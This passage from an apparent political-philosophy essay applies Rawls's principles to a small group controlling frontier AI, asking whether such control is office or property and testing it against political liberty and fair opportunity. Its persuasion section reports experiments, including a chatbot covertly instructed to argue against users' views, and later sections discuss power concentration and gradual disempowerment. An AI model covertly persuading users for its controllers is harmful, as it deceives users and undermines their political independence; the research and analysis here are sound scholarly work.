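Formal titles can also overstate control. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make its decision last. Someone who listed powers using only the company's charter would have concluded that the board was in control.

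Some powers belong on the list even though nobody has used them. Directors who know that trustees can remove them may behave differently for years, even if no one is ever removed, and on the republican view of freedom a power to interfere matters even if it is never used. A better test than past use is whether the holders could use the power against the wishes of the people it is meant to restrain. They would need to know what is going on, have someone able to take over, and not depend on those people for their own positions.

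The record at Anthropic does not settle this. The Trust has appointed directors, including Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan in April 2026, but removing a director the founders wanted to keep would be much stronger evidence of its power. The same test applies to B. A citizens' council's right to dismiss the five would belong in the inventory only if the engineers kept working and the data centres kept running after the council used it.

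## Deciding whether control of AI is an office or a kind of property

The five people in arrangement B could accept the whole list of powers and still deny that any of them is a power of office in Rawls's sense. They could say that their company is a private association, like a club or a university, so Rawls's principles do not apply inside it. They could say that the company influences people but holds no office over them, or that control of an AI comes with owning it and is therefore a form of wealth. The last reply would help them most, because money can make up for a loss of wealth.

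### Private associations and the basic structure

Rawls's principles apply directly to courts and tax systems, but a chess club can choose its president however it likes, because members who dislike the result can leave and lose very little. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that at least some uses of AI now belong with courts and tax systems. He describes the basic structure as "a composite of sociotechnical systems", meaning that people and machines together make up its institutions. In credit scoring, one of his examples, a borrower whom the software labels a risk has to pay more for a loan, which makes the predicted default more likely.

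Gabriel argues that principles of justice apply to such AI systems for two reasons. The systems now shape decisions about credit, insurance and welfare, so they help to maintain background justice, the conditions that keep separate bargains fair over time. They also profoundly affect people's life chances. He concludes that private goals alone cannot justify an organisation's use of AI in these settings, and that developers and deployers should test the systems beforehand and explain them in non-technical terms.

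This does not yet cover the five. Gabriel intends his conclusion to apply to the design and development of AI, but his argument starts with institutions that already belong to the basic structure and then extends to the tools they use. A court must answer for the risk scores it relies on, but the company that supplies those scores might have no more duties of justice than the court's furniture supplier.

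Westerstrand (2025) argues in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* that the suppliers do have such duties. One of her cases is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it was more likely to overestimate the risk for black defendants and to underestimate it for white ones. The developer replied that the program was fair by a different measure. So a company had chosen what fairness would mean in a courtroom and debated that choice with journalists, while the court and the defendants could not see how the program reached its recommendations. The developer of a frontier model makes such choices for many institutions at once.

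On the opposing view, the laws that govern firms must satisfy the principles of justice, but a firm only has to obey those laws. Singer (2015), in *There Is No Rawlsian Theory of Corporate Governance*, denies that the corporation is part of the basic structure, although he considers this a weakness in Rawls's theory. Welch and Ly (2017) explain that one reason to limit the principles in this way is to respect people's freedom to choose and to associate. Another reason is that a bakery cannot work out whether each of its decisions benefits the country's least advantaged people, and voters cannot remove a baker who gets such questions wrong, as they can a legislator.

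Westerstrand replies that Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure although families make no laws, so an institution doesn't need the power to legislate to qualify. She also doubts that regulation is enough, because companies lobby the regulators and the effects of complex systems often become clear only after deployment. Her point about families is good. Her doubts show that regulation is difficult, but not that developers would do better if we gave them responsibility for justice. She expects responsible conduct to be good for business, and cites a Deloitte survey in which 89 per cent of executives agreed that their own firm's ethical frameworks support innovation. The survey is weak evidence that those frameworks would ever stop a profitable product.

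Placing their company outside the basic structure helps the five less than they might hope, because legislatures write the company law that lets a founder hold most of the votes with a small part of the shares. *Are Rawlsian Considerations of Corporate Governance Illiberal?* (2016), a reply to Singer, argues that corporate governance legally coerces citizens even if employees are free to leave. So we can treat the five's company as a private association and still ask whether a just legal system would let any association have this much control. *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (2020) suggests that much of the debate has mischaracterised the relevant questions about corporations. Answering the question about company law would require knowing how firms work internally. Norman (2015), in *Rawls on Markets and Corporate Governance*, complains that egalitarian philosophers have mostly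 avoided this subject, even though they expect a just society to contain large firms.

Blanc and Al-Amoudi offer the most usable criterion for what belongs to the basic structure. A rule or practice qualifies if it affects the primary goods that people can expect in a social position they did not choose and cannot escape. For authority, income and self-respect, they count only effects on the worst-off position. Most business decisions, such as where to build a factory, do not qualify, because customers and employees can usually go elsewhere.

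By this criterion, the same power can be private in one year and part of the basic structure in another. If one of several competing developers makes its model more cautious, users can switch to another, which they cannot do in B. The five's standing instructions and their power to withdraw service would therefore both count as part of the basic structure if the poorest citizens depended on the AI for work or benefits. The rationing of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is harder to classify, because organisations outside the programme probably could not get an equivalent tool elsewhere, but this lasted only about two months.

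### Offices and informal influence

Rawls defined an institution as "a public system of rules which defines offices and positions", with their rights, duties, powers and immunities. This definition does not limit offices to governments. Rawls also distinguished the rules of an institution from the strategies people use within it. For instance, a parliament's rules determine who may call a vote, but a party leader who is good at trading favours is using a strategy and gains no extra office by it.

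Power over other people is a wider category than office. According to Lazar (2024), *Automatic Authorities*, one person has power over another if he can get her to do what she otherwise would not, by affecting her interests, changing her options, or shaping her beliefs and desires. People can use AI in all three ways: employers use it to monitor staff, image generators refuse some requests, and search engines select what people read. Lazar measures such power by how strongly it affects a person, how much of her life it covers, and how many people are subject to it. Somebody who could shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent would have almost no power over any one of them but might decide a close election.

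Lazar holds that whoever has such power should use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. His best example of missing authority comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health agencies wanted phones to help trace the contacts of infected people. An effective app needed the cooperation of Apple and Google, which adopted a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. The companies may have struck the right balance, but Lazar denies that they had the authority to make that decision.

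The managers who made that decision held offices at Apple and Google but none in public health. The five likewise hold posts defined by company law and the company's charter, but no rule gives them authority over a hospital or a school. They could therefore argue that they merely influence outsiders, as a popular newspaper does.

One way to separate powers of office from influence is to ask whether the effect depends on a right that the law enforces. An editor loses influence when readers stop believing the paper, but a developer can cut off a hospital without persuading anyone, because the law backs its right to refuse service. By this test, choosing users, withdrawing service, training a model and withholding its weights are clearly powers of office. Standing instructions are a mixed case, because a refusal takes away an option, while a slant in the model's answers only affects users who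 accept it. Even so, the right to decide on the slant belongs to a post, just as the head of a state broadcaster holds an office even though she can only use it to influence people.

Secret internal use of a model raises a different problem, because Rawls's definition requires public rules. Rawls allowed members of part of an institution to make rules that only they know, provided that the rules serve generally accepted ends and "others are not adversely affected". The five could rely on this exception if they used an unreleased model to tidy their accounts, but not if they used it to outmanoeuvre a regulator. In that case, the secrecy would be a further objection to their conduct.

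This test has a loophole. The five could resign their posts and advise engineers who always did what they suggested. They would then hold no office, although nothing would have changed for anyone else. Rawls's third primary good, the powers and prerogatives of offices, fits that arrangement badly, but the fair value of the political liberties concerns influence with or without a title. Lazar also raises the possibility that AI systems which nobody effectively controls may exercise power themselves, in which case there would be no office-holder to question or dismiss.

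### Can control be reduced to wealth?

People control a frontier model because they own the company, the chips or the weights, or because the owners have appointed them. All of these assets have a price. Control itself has one too, since investors often pay more for shares with votes than for otherwise identical shares without them. Anyone rich enough can buy control from whoever holds it. If we record the five's fortunes at full market value, we have already counted their control, so a separate entry for authority would count it twice.

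By the same reasoning, everyone else loses only what their share of control could be sold for. Suppose a citizen of A could sell her tiny share for $200 a year. In B she loses the $200 and gains $30,000. On this view she has no more reason to complain than someone who gives up a small shareholding for a large pension.

The philosopher Joshua Cohen suggested a way to resist the first step, from ownership to control. *Three Rawlsian Routes towards Economic Democracy* (O'Neill, 2008) quotes his advice to "unbundle" ownership and then consider different ways of distributing the rights it contains. The owner of a machine normally has the right to use it, decide how other people use it, keep what it earns, sell it and leave it to her children, but the law can give these rights to different people. In O'Neill's example, investors keep their capital while workers gain a right to take part in decisions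 about how the firm uses it. Anthropic's share classes already separate most of the voting power from most of the profits. Owning an AI therefore includes controlling it only where the law assigns both to the same person.

An office can be sold, so a separate right to control AI could be an office even if its holder can sell it. Defenders of reducing control to wealth can reply that such a right is still an asset, but something can be both an asset and an office. Before the Revolution, French families bought seats on the country's high courts and passed them on to their heirs. A seat was part of the family's wealth, and its holder was still a judge. Its price reflected what a buyer would pay to sit on the court and didn't measure what it was like for a litigant to have his case decided there.

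The $200 market price of one citizen's share in controlling AI understates what the shares are worth together, because one share can do so little alone. A single vote in a national election would also sell for little, since it almost never changes the result. But if somebody bought every vote at that price, the sellers would lose far more than they were paid, because together the votes decide who governs.

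O'Neill adds that, in practice, a government can redistribute income after a firm has earned it, but can redistribute authority only by changing who makes decisions during production.

Some rights do reduce to wealth. A shareholder whose votes can never affect the outcome holds only wealth, and the right to choose between two subscription prices is close to wealth when customers have good alternatives. But the five's power to decide what the AI will refuse to do for a whole country is not just a form of wealth, even if it makes them rich.

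### Objections from property rights

The five might concede that the law could separate control from ownership, but object that it has no right to do so. Rawls would disagree, because his list of basic liberties includes neither private ownership of the means of production nor an equal right to control them. Section 11 of *A Theory of Justice* also leaves out freedom of contract in its laissez-faire form. Section 32 of *Justice as Fairness* explains that the list includes only personal property because it supports the independence and self-respect people need to develop their two moral powers. Rawls thought neither of the wider rights was necessary for this, but a legislature may still introduce either, depending on the country's history and circumstances.

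O'Neill points out that Rawls rejected a basic right to share in control combined with social ownership, so Rawls's reasons may not apply to a right of control that leaves ownership in private hands.

Rawls treats property as an institution whose rules must themselves be just. Robert Nozick rejected this approach in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that things "come into the world already attached to people having entitlements over them". In his view, someone who acquires a thing justly, or receives it freely from its rightful owner, is entitled to it whatever the overall distribution. In his best-known example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick saw no injustice in the result because everyone chose to pay. The five can likewise say that their investors and customers chose to give them money.

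They would also have to accept Nozick's rule that nobody's property may leave others worse off than they would have been without it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if his is the only one left because the others dried up. But a researcher who invents a cure may refuse to sell it, since the sick are no worse off than before. The five resemble the researcher when they first release their AI. Once hospitals and banks have scrapped their old systems, cutting them off could leave people worse off than if the AI had never existed, which makes the five much more like the owner of the water hole.

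John Tomasi's *Free Market Fairness* (2012) is more awkward for Rawls, because Tomasi accepts the idea of citizens with moral powers and argues that it supports strong economic liberties. A dog groomer may express her view of a good life as fully in her own shop as someone else does in a church. Tomasi therefore counts owning productive property as a basic liberty. According to Zhou's *First Principle of Justice and Property-owning Democracy*, James Nickel and Benjamin Barros also find Rawls's case for a short list of economic liberties partly unconvincing.

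If Tomasi's argument covered the five, they would not need the $60,000, because the priority of liberty would protect their control even if it made everyone poorer. But the groomer's case supports authority over her own shop, not over the tools that every other shop depends on. If the five can refuse to serve her, their control threatens the independence that Tomasi wants to protect. His argument is a good reason to let people found and run AI companies, but a poor reason to let five of them keep sole control of a system that nobody can avoid.

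### People in other countries

Rawls designed his two principles for a single society, which he imagined as closed to the rest of the world. Frontier AI crosses national borders. A company in San Francisco may write the instructions for a model that a clinic in Nairobi relies on, and the clinic's nurses cannot vote for anyone who regulates that company. Westerstrand acknowledges that Rawls's theory has limits in global settings and offers her proposals only for democracies.

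In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined a second original position in which the parties represent whole peoples. They agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, honour human rights and help societies too burdened to run decent institutions, but they do not adopt a global difference principle. Rawls gave the example of two equally wealthy countries, one of which industrialises while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and he thought it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the second.

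By that reasoning, a country that chose not to build AI has no claim on the profits of one that did. But the pastoral country in Rawls's example stays independent. If its hospitals and ministries came to run on a system that foreigners could switch off, it could object to its loss of independence without appealing to a global difference principle.

Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), argued that trade and investment had already created a global basic structure. He concluded that the parties in the original position should not know which country they belong to, and would choose a difference principle for the whole world. Thomas Pogge defended a global original position in *Realizing Rawls* (1989). He later drew attention to international rules that let whoever seizes power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. These rules create powers,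 and Pogge held that the rules must be justified to the people who suffer under them. An AI company's rights abroad also depend on rules of this kind, since foreign courts enforce its contracts and patents.

Dependence on a foreign AI could be much deeper than dependence on imported steel, which strengthens Beitz's case for a global basic structure. That does not automatically favour A, because if "public institutions answerable to voters" means the voters of one country, the nurses in Nairobi have no more control in A than in B. The figures of $30,000 and $60,000 would also have to describe the poorest people in the world, few of whom have close to $30,000 now. On Rawls's own view, the nurses' government could object to either arrangement if it threatened the country's independence, while on Beitz's and Pogge's views the nurses could object themselves.

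### Four positions classified

| Position | Part of the basic structure? | Office? | Reducible to wealth? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of an AI developer | Where people cannot avoid the company's decisions | Yes, under company law and the charter | The pay and shares are wealth, but the post is not | Office |
| Trustee who elects directors | Where the developer itself qualifies | Yes, with narrow powers | No, if the post carries no profits | Office |
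| Regulator | Yes | Yes, under public law | No, and selling a decision is a crime | Office |
| Ordinary user | The rules on access may be | No | Largely, since money buys the access | Access, without control |

Whether the chief executive's or the trustee's post belongs to the basic structure depends on the market. If there are several good alternatives to her system, the chief executive holds an office within a private association, and the law's main task is to keep those alternatives open. If hers is the only system the poorest citizens can use, her post is closer to a public office, whatever the charter calls it. Her shares do not affect this, because she could sell them all and keep the post.

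A trustee's powers are narrow, but choosing most of the directors is still a prerogative of office. The trustee has no claim on profits, so the post is also the clearest private-sector counterexample to the idea that control is a form of wealth. A regulator's powers may be just as narrow, but public law sets both the powers and their limits, so citizens can change them without owning anything.

An ordinary user only has access to a model, and loses it when the subscription ends. Someone who runs her own copy of a model's weights controls that copy. If she uses it for her household accounts, it is personal property like any other software, but if she uses it to run a town's benefits office, she has power over the applicants because of her job.

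## Testing control of AI against equal political liberty

Once nobody can avoid the AI, the main powers that the five hold in arrangement B are offices in Rawls's sense, and the first principle applies to them before any question of income. In section 11 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that infringements of the basic equal liberties "cannot be justified, or compensated for, by greater social and economic advantages". If the five's control infringes political liberty, the $60,000 can neither justify the infringement nor compensate for it.

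The rule allows one kind of defence of B, because basic liberties may limit one another. A bill of rights stops a majority from banning a religion, and Rawls defended such limits as making other liberties more secure. The five could similarly argue that they keep a dangerous tool away from a vengeful majority. But a bill of rights restricts everyone alike, whereas B takes a say from everyone except the five, so it has to meet a stricter condition. Under Rawls's first priority rule, quoted in a Pomona College course handout (2015), the people with less liberty must find the arrangement acceptable. A citizen might accept B to protect her other liberties if she thought shared control would end in persecution. The extra $30,000 would be irrelevant to that argument.

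### The vote and its fair value

Everyone in B may still have a vote, but those votes must also be able to decide policy. Rawls gave authority over basic social policy to an elected legislature whose role was more than advisory, and he expected a firm majority to get its way eventually, by constitutional amendment if necessary. If no law could make the five change the AI's instructions or keep a hospital connected, citizens would have lost part of their political liberty. If the legislature keeps that authority, the case against B depends on whether citizens' political liberty keeps its fair value.

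For most liberties, Rawls distinguished the liberty from its worth, meaning how useful it is to the person who has it. A rich believer and a poor one have the same religious liberty, though only the rich one can afford a pilgrimage. Rawls thought that a state which tried to equalize the worth of religious liberty would have to spend more on people whose faith calls for pilgrimages and cathedrals, and that this would set citizens against one another. He left the worth of these liberties to the difference principle, which gives the least advantaged as much as possible to use their liberties with. B does well by that standard, since people can do more with their liberties on $60,000 than on $30,000.

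The political liberties are the only liberties whose worth Rawls required to be roughly equal for rich and poor. He singled them out because the political process is a public facility with "limited space", in which people with greater means can combine to exclude those with less. A country can have only one law on a given subject, whereas one person's pilgrimage need not prevent another's. On a natural reading, some people's gain in political influence is therefore other people's loss, so doubling the income of the poorest gives them no more say if the five's influence has grown faster.

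Rawls wrote this guarantee into the first principle, so the rule against compensation covers it too. The case against B needs this step, because extra income can make up for a loss in the worth of other liberties. A defender might cite Rawls's own call for "compensating steps" to preserve fair value, but he meant measures that restore people's influence, such as public money for political parties, rather than payments to people who have lost it.

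Since fair value compares only equally able and motivated citizens, an eloquent campaigner may still win more arguments than a shy one. Edmundson, in *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production*, adds that people of every class must also have a roughly equal chance of acquiring that ability and motivation. The five may therefore keep the influence their eloquence brings, but not the influence they get from deciding what the AI does. Edmundson also asks how anyone could measure political influence objectively. Rawls required only rough equality and gave no scale for measuring it, so a small advantage for the five might be impossible to judge.

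### Persuasion

The five could gain influence through persuasion only if the AI can change people's political views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did.

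Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human. The AI's advantage seems to come from volume, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

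These results are directly relevant to fair value because practice and prize money did not make up for lacking the AI, even for some of the world's best debaters. In the fourth experiment, the AI also raised average charity donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

However, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later. The researchers also paid volunteers to have a conversation of about fifteen minutes, which most voters would not sit through.

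Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a scenario closer to what people fear from the owner of a popular chatbot. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

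Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the covert argument would have moved support by about 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. Few conversations gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income, and 40 per cent of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Participants who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded, and the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

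So chatbots can persuade people, but a secret campaign run through a general-purpose chatbot looks weak. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect even smaller effects in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to persuade. They also point out that a company that manipulates its users can lose them. The five would worry less about this, since dissatisfied users in B have no comparable system to switch to.

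The five would not need secrecy either. They could let one party use the AI to write to millions of voters and refuse it to the other. They could also sell it to both but decide which positions it will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that suppliers would then gain influence even if every user had equal access. Neither experiment measured what a developer would gain, so this remains a forecast, though there is good evidence for its first step.

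### Lobbying and a state that depends on the five

Rich people influenced politics long before AI. Rawls called universal suffrage "an insufficient counterpoise" when private donors pay for parties and elections, because measures the donors dislike seldom get a proper hearing. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* describes a possible feedback loop in which AI widens inequality, inequality gives elites more influence, and the weakened democracy can no longer reduce inequality. Zuckerman's *AI's railroad to corruption* compares the power of today's largest AI companies with the Gilded Age, the period of railway fortunes and political corruption in late nineteenth-century America.

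The general link between wealth and influence is much better established than these predictions about AI. B's higher incomes do not remove the loop, because it depends on the gap between the five and everyone else, and the poorest can have twice as much money in B and still fall further behind.

The government's dependence on their AI would give the five a kind of influence that ordinary donors lack. A donor has to ask for favours, but if the tax office, the army and the hospitals all run on one AI, ministers will consider what its suppliers want before they draft a law, even if the suppliers never threaten them. Voters would still choose the ministers, but the ministers would have to satisfy both the voters and the five.

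So far, governments have had more power than AI companies. The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic in 2026 partly because it could buy AI from other companies. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future if aligned superintelligence arrives this century. He considers company leaders acting alone a smaller danger than heads of government, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In B, stopping the five could also mean stopping the hospitals. A government would still have its police and courts, but it would become more reluctant to use them as dependence on the five grew.

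### Replacing the people who can refuse

Citizens also have political influence because rulers need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service, and that this reliance helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. If AI does the work of soldiers and officials and produces most of the taxable income, a government has much less to lose by ignoring the public.

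The same thing can happen inside a company. OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave. That threat would have had little force if AI could have done their jobs. If the five could run their company almost alone, one of the most practical checks on them would be gone.

Kulveit and colleagues' main precedent is the rentier state, whose government gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can therefore be less responsive to its citizens. This comparison is awkward for the defender of B. If the government funds the $60,000 by taxing the AI's profits, it depends on the five for revenue, while citizens depend on the government for income. The money meant to compensate for the loss of control could then reduce citizens' influence further. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome, in which people stay prosperous through schemes such as basic income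 while their part in economic decisions shrinks.

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Myerson (2026) reaches a related conclusion from the kinds of jobs AI may replace. During the COVID-19 pandemic, "networkers" could work from home because they mostly received, processed and sent information, while "caretakers" had to be physically present. The number of networkers grew in the twentieth century as large organisations needed more people to guide their decisions, and Myerson thinks this educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI can learn to do the networkers' jobs, and larger organisations would then need fewer people to direct them.

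Evidence for one part of this process comes from China. GeekWire's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* describes research that found that local unrest led the authorities to buy facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is a measured effect of AI on people's ability to pressure their rulers. But those rulers were officials of an authoritarian state, so we can infer little from the finding about private developers in a democracy.

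The rest of the argument is a forecast. Myerson calls current predictions of this kind "informed speculation", and Kulveit and colleagues rely on argument and historical analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a mechanism-based critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Oil states are an imperfect guide too, because Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. There is less reason to expect the same result in a democracy that enters the transition with B's institutions already under strain.

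### Is a say over AI a basic liberty in itself?

If a say over AI were itself a basic liberty, B would violate the first principle even if the five stayed out of politics. Rawls judged a liberty's significance by how much people need it for the full and informed exercise of their two moral powers, the sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good.

O'Neill argues that a say in decisions at work could pass this test. People who help run a firm practise the kind of deliberation that democratic politics needs. Rigid hierarchies may also weaken people's capacity to direct their own lives, an argument Schwartz made about routine jobs. O'Neill grants that people can take part in politics without such practice, but stresses that Rawls asked for the full exercise of the moral powers, which is more than the minimum.

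Rawls had already rejected a similar proposal. In *Marxism, Morality, and Social Justice* (1990), Rodney Peffer added to Rawls's principles an equal right to take part in all social decision-making within the institutions one belongs to. Rawls agreed with most of Peffer's principles but objected that this one seemed to require socialism, a choice he left to each country. As O'Neill notes, Peffer ranked the right below the basic liberties, so Rawls's objection would be even stronger if the right were made a basic liberty.

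O'Neill replies first that we should work out what justice requires before asking which economic systems can provide it, so we cannot reject a principle merely because only socialism would satisfy it. The second reply, which is more useful against Rawls, is that separating the rights that make up ownership could give workers a say without socialism.

Even so, O'Neill concludes that the argument is "rather difficult to defend". His main doubt, which Hsieh's distinction also raised about meaningful work, is that people may be able to develop the same abilities elsewhere.

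The argument is weaker still for AI. A job shapes a person's whole week, whereas an occasional vote on an AI's instructions would give her very little practice in deliberation. Peffer's right also covers only institutions that people belong to, and a patient hardly belongs to the company whose AI her hospital uses. The patient has a better claim under the political liberty she already has. If the AI is part of the basic structure, she and her fellow citizens are entitled to set its rules through their legislature without a new basic liberty.

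O'Neill has more confidence in a second argument, about democratic character. He claims only that taking part in decisions at work helps people acquire the habits, such as fairness and willingness to compromise, that keep a just constitution stable. John Stuart Mill thought that a democracy confined to central government could spread a desire to dominate instead of these habits. The philosopher Jon Elster objected to such arguments on the grounds that participation educates people only if they take part for a reason other than education. O'Neill answers with the example of a baseball player, who tries to win even though the point of professional baseball is to entertain.

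Clubs and unions can build character too, but O'Neill points out that most people spend more time at work than in any other association outside the family. AI could undermine this reply by taking over much of the work that now involves discussion and judgment. Democracies would then need other places where people can learn to decide things together. A citizens' panel that helped write the AI's standing instructions might be one, at least for its members.

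O'Neill leaves the form of participation to legislatures and experiment, and does not claim it as a constitutional right. So the argument from democratic character gives citizens a reason to want shared control, but it does not make Rawls's rule against compensation apply. The defender of B could propose building the same habits another way.

### Can rules protect politics and leave control alone?

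The defender's best reply to the argument from fair value is that the argument supports limiting the political influence of the people who control AI, rather than their control of it. Newspaper owners and bankers also have more influence than other citizens, and Rawls suggested public funding of elections, limits on campaign contributions and more even access to the media, rather than forbidding anyone to run a newspaper or a bank. A country could adopt all of these measures and still leave the five in charge of the AI.

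How far such rules would help depends on the source of the influence:

| Source of the five's influence | Rule that might contain it | What the rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Donations and lobbying | Public money for parties, limits on donations, published records of meetings | Enforcers whose budgets and software do not depend on the five |
| Persuasive AI | The same models and terms for every party, outside tests for political bias | Testers who can examine the model without the five's permission |
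| The state's dependence | A legal duty to keep supplying essential services, with a tested substitute | Staff and computers that can take over if the five refuse |
| Replacement of officials and soldiers | People in key posts with the right to refuse orders | Acceptance of slower and more expensive government |

The five would keep most of their control under the first two rules. Equal terms for every party would also fit Rawls's view, which allows some regulation of speech and the press but no restrictions on content. A law that dictated the AI's political answers would be harder to reconcile with that view. Outside tests seem feasible because, as Velez and colleagues note, covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's output, where auditors can look for it.

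The rule on dependence is different because it takes away one of the five's main powers, the power to withdraw service from the state. Public officials would be able to run a capable system without them. Campaign finance law cannot remove that power. Real protection for politics therefore requires some public control over AI, and more of it the more the state depends on the five.

Edmundson doubts that rules protecting politics from the influence of great concentrations of wealth are enough. He distinguishes such rules from measures that prevent the concentrations, and he concludes that only public ownership of the main means of production can guarantee fair value. He thinks prudent framers of a constitution would not risk leaving the question to later legislators, whom the owners might already influence. That risk is serious in B, where the legislature would have to write the protective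 rules while its members relied on the five's AI.

But public ownership carries a similar risk. Officials who controlled the leading AI could use it to stay in office, and the Chinese evidence concerns this kind of power. Rawls wanted legislators and parties in a socialist society to be independent of government control and bureaucratic power, just as he wanted them to be independent of private wealth elsewhere. Arrangement A therefore needs protective rules too. Having public institutions is not enough to pass the test, because voters must be able to remove the officials in charge without those officials using the AI to stop them.

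Without effective protection, B fails. The five could choose which party gets the most persuasive AI, and ministers could not safely defy them. Much of the evidence for these dangers still consists of forecasts, but Rawls asked for a guarantee of fair value, so the burden is on the five to show that their control is safe for politics. Raising the $60,000 would not help, because B fails under the first principle.

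With effective protection, B can pass. The legislature must be able to overrule the five and keep essential services running without them, every party must have the AI on equal terms, and outsiders must be able to check that the rules work. The five could still decide what to build, whom to hire and what to charge most customers. They would have much less control than in the original B, and the $60,000 still counts in their favour only in this reduced version.

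## Testing who can reach the positions of control

Even the reduced version of B leaves the five in posts that other people might want, so the next question under Rawls's theory is who has a chance of getting them. Fair equality of opportunity ranks above the difference principle, so the extra $30,000 cannot make up for unfair access.

### The argument from exclusion

In section 14 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls ruled out closing offices to some people, even though he allowed that restricted offices could still attract superior talent and encourage better performance, and that everyone might benefit. His reason was that the people shut out "would be right in feeling unjustly treated even though they benefited".

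People excluded from positions of control lose the external rewards of office, such as a high salary, which money can replace. They also lose the self-realization that comes from "a skillful and devoted exercise of social duties", which Rawls called one of the main forms of human good.

Suppose the five decide that only their own children may succeed them. They train the children from the age of ten, the handovers go smoothly, and the least advantaged keep their $60,000. A bus driver's daughter who would do the job equally well can never have it. More money would not give her the work or the responsibility.

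Taylor (2004), in *Self-Realization and the Priority of Fair Equality of Opportunity*, describes a more realistic conflict between opportunity and income. Educating a child from a poor family to a high standard can be very expensive. A government might get a better return by spending its education budget on children who are already advantaged, then taxing their earnings to help the poor. The difference principle alone could favour this plan, but the priority of fair opportunity forbids it. The five would face the same objection if they recruited only from three expensive universities and gave the savings to the poorest.

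### Does opportunity deserve to rank above income?

Rawls gave almost no argument for this ranking beyond the passage on exclusion. In a footnote to the 2001 book, he mentioned critics who found the ranking too strong and admitted, "At present I do not know what is best here".

Larry Alexander objected that the ranking made a fetish of people's role as producers. He also feared that fair opportunity could become a "black hole" for resources, since a society can always spend more on evening out children's chances. Richard Arneson argued in *Against Rawlsian Equality of Opportunity* (1999) that people disagree about how much work matters. Some want responsibility, and others want a job that pays for what they enjoy. Rawls's theory does not rank ways of life, so Arneson saw no basis in it for putting satisfying work above the things money buys. The defender of B can use this objection, because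 many citizens would never want to run an AI company and would take the $30,000.

Taylor defends the ranking by copying the structure of Rawls's argument for liberty. Rawls placed the basic liberties above income because they protect people's interest in shaping all their other aims, and he considered that interest more important than any of those aims. Taylor argues that fair opportunity protects a similarly important interest, self-realization through demanding skills. He argues that getting better at something difficult keeps life from becoming dull, whereas extra consumption eventually becomes routine. Jobs matter more than hobbies for self-realization because they take up so much time and energy and provide people's living, so he applies the principle to governments, companies and universities but not to chess clubs.

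Taylor answers Arneson by drawing on Immanuel Kant. Taylor treats self-realization as part of autonomy, meaning independence from impulse and circumstance, because learning a hard skill requires people to overcome short-sightedness and fear of failure. Kant ranked morality above prudence and prudence above skill. Taylor matches this order to Rawls's priorities, with justice first, then liberty, then fair opportunity. If autonomy is the foundation of Rawls's whole theory, protecting self-realization does not simply favour ambitious people's tastes.

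The weak step is the claim that consumption can never replace self-realization. Taylor admits that Rawls never made this claim. Loi points out in *Taking Self-Realization Seriously* (2013) that the ranking holds only if self-realization through work is infinitely more important than anything the worst off could gain from the opposite order. But an extra $30,000 a year would let a cleaner work shorter hours and pursue self-realization by studying the cello. Kant's duty to develop one's talents is also imperfect, which leaves people some choice about how to fulfil it. And someone with no chance of becoming one of the five can still become a surgeon, unless AI has taken over that work too.

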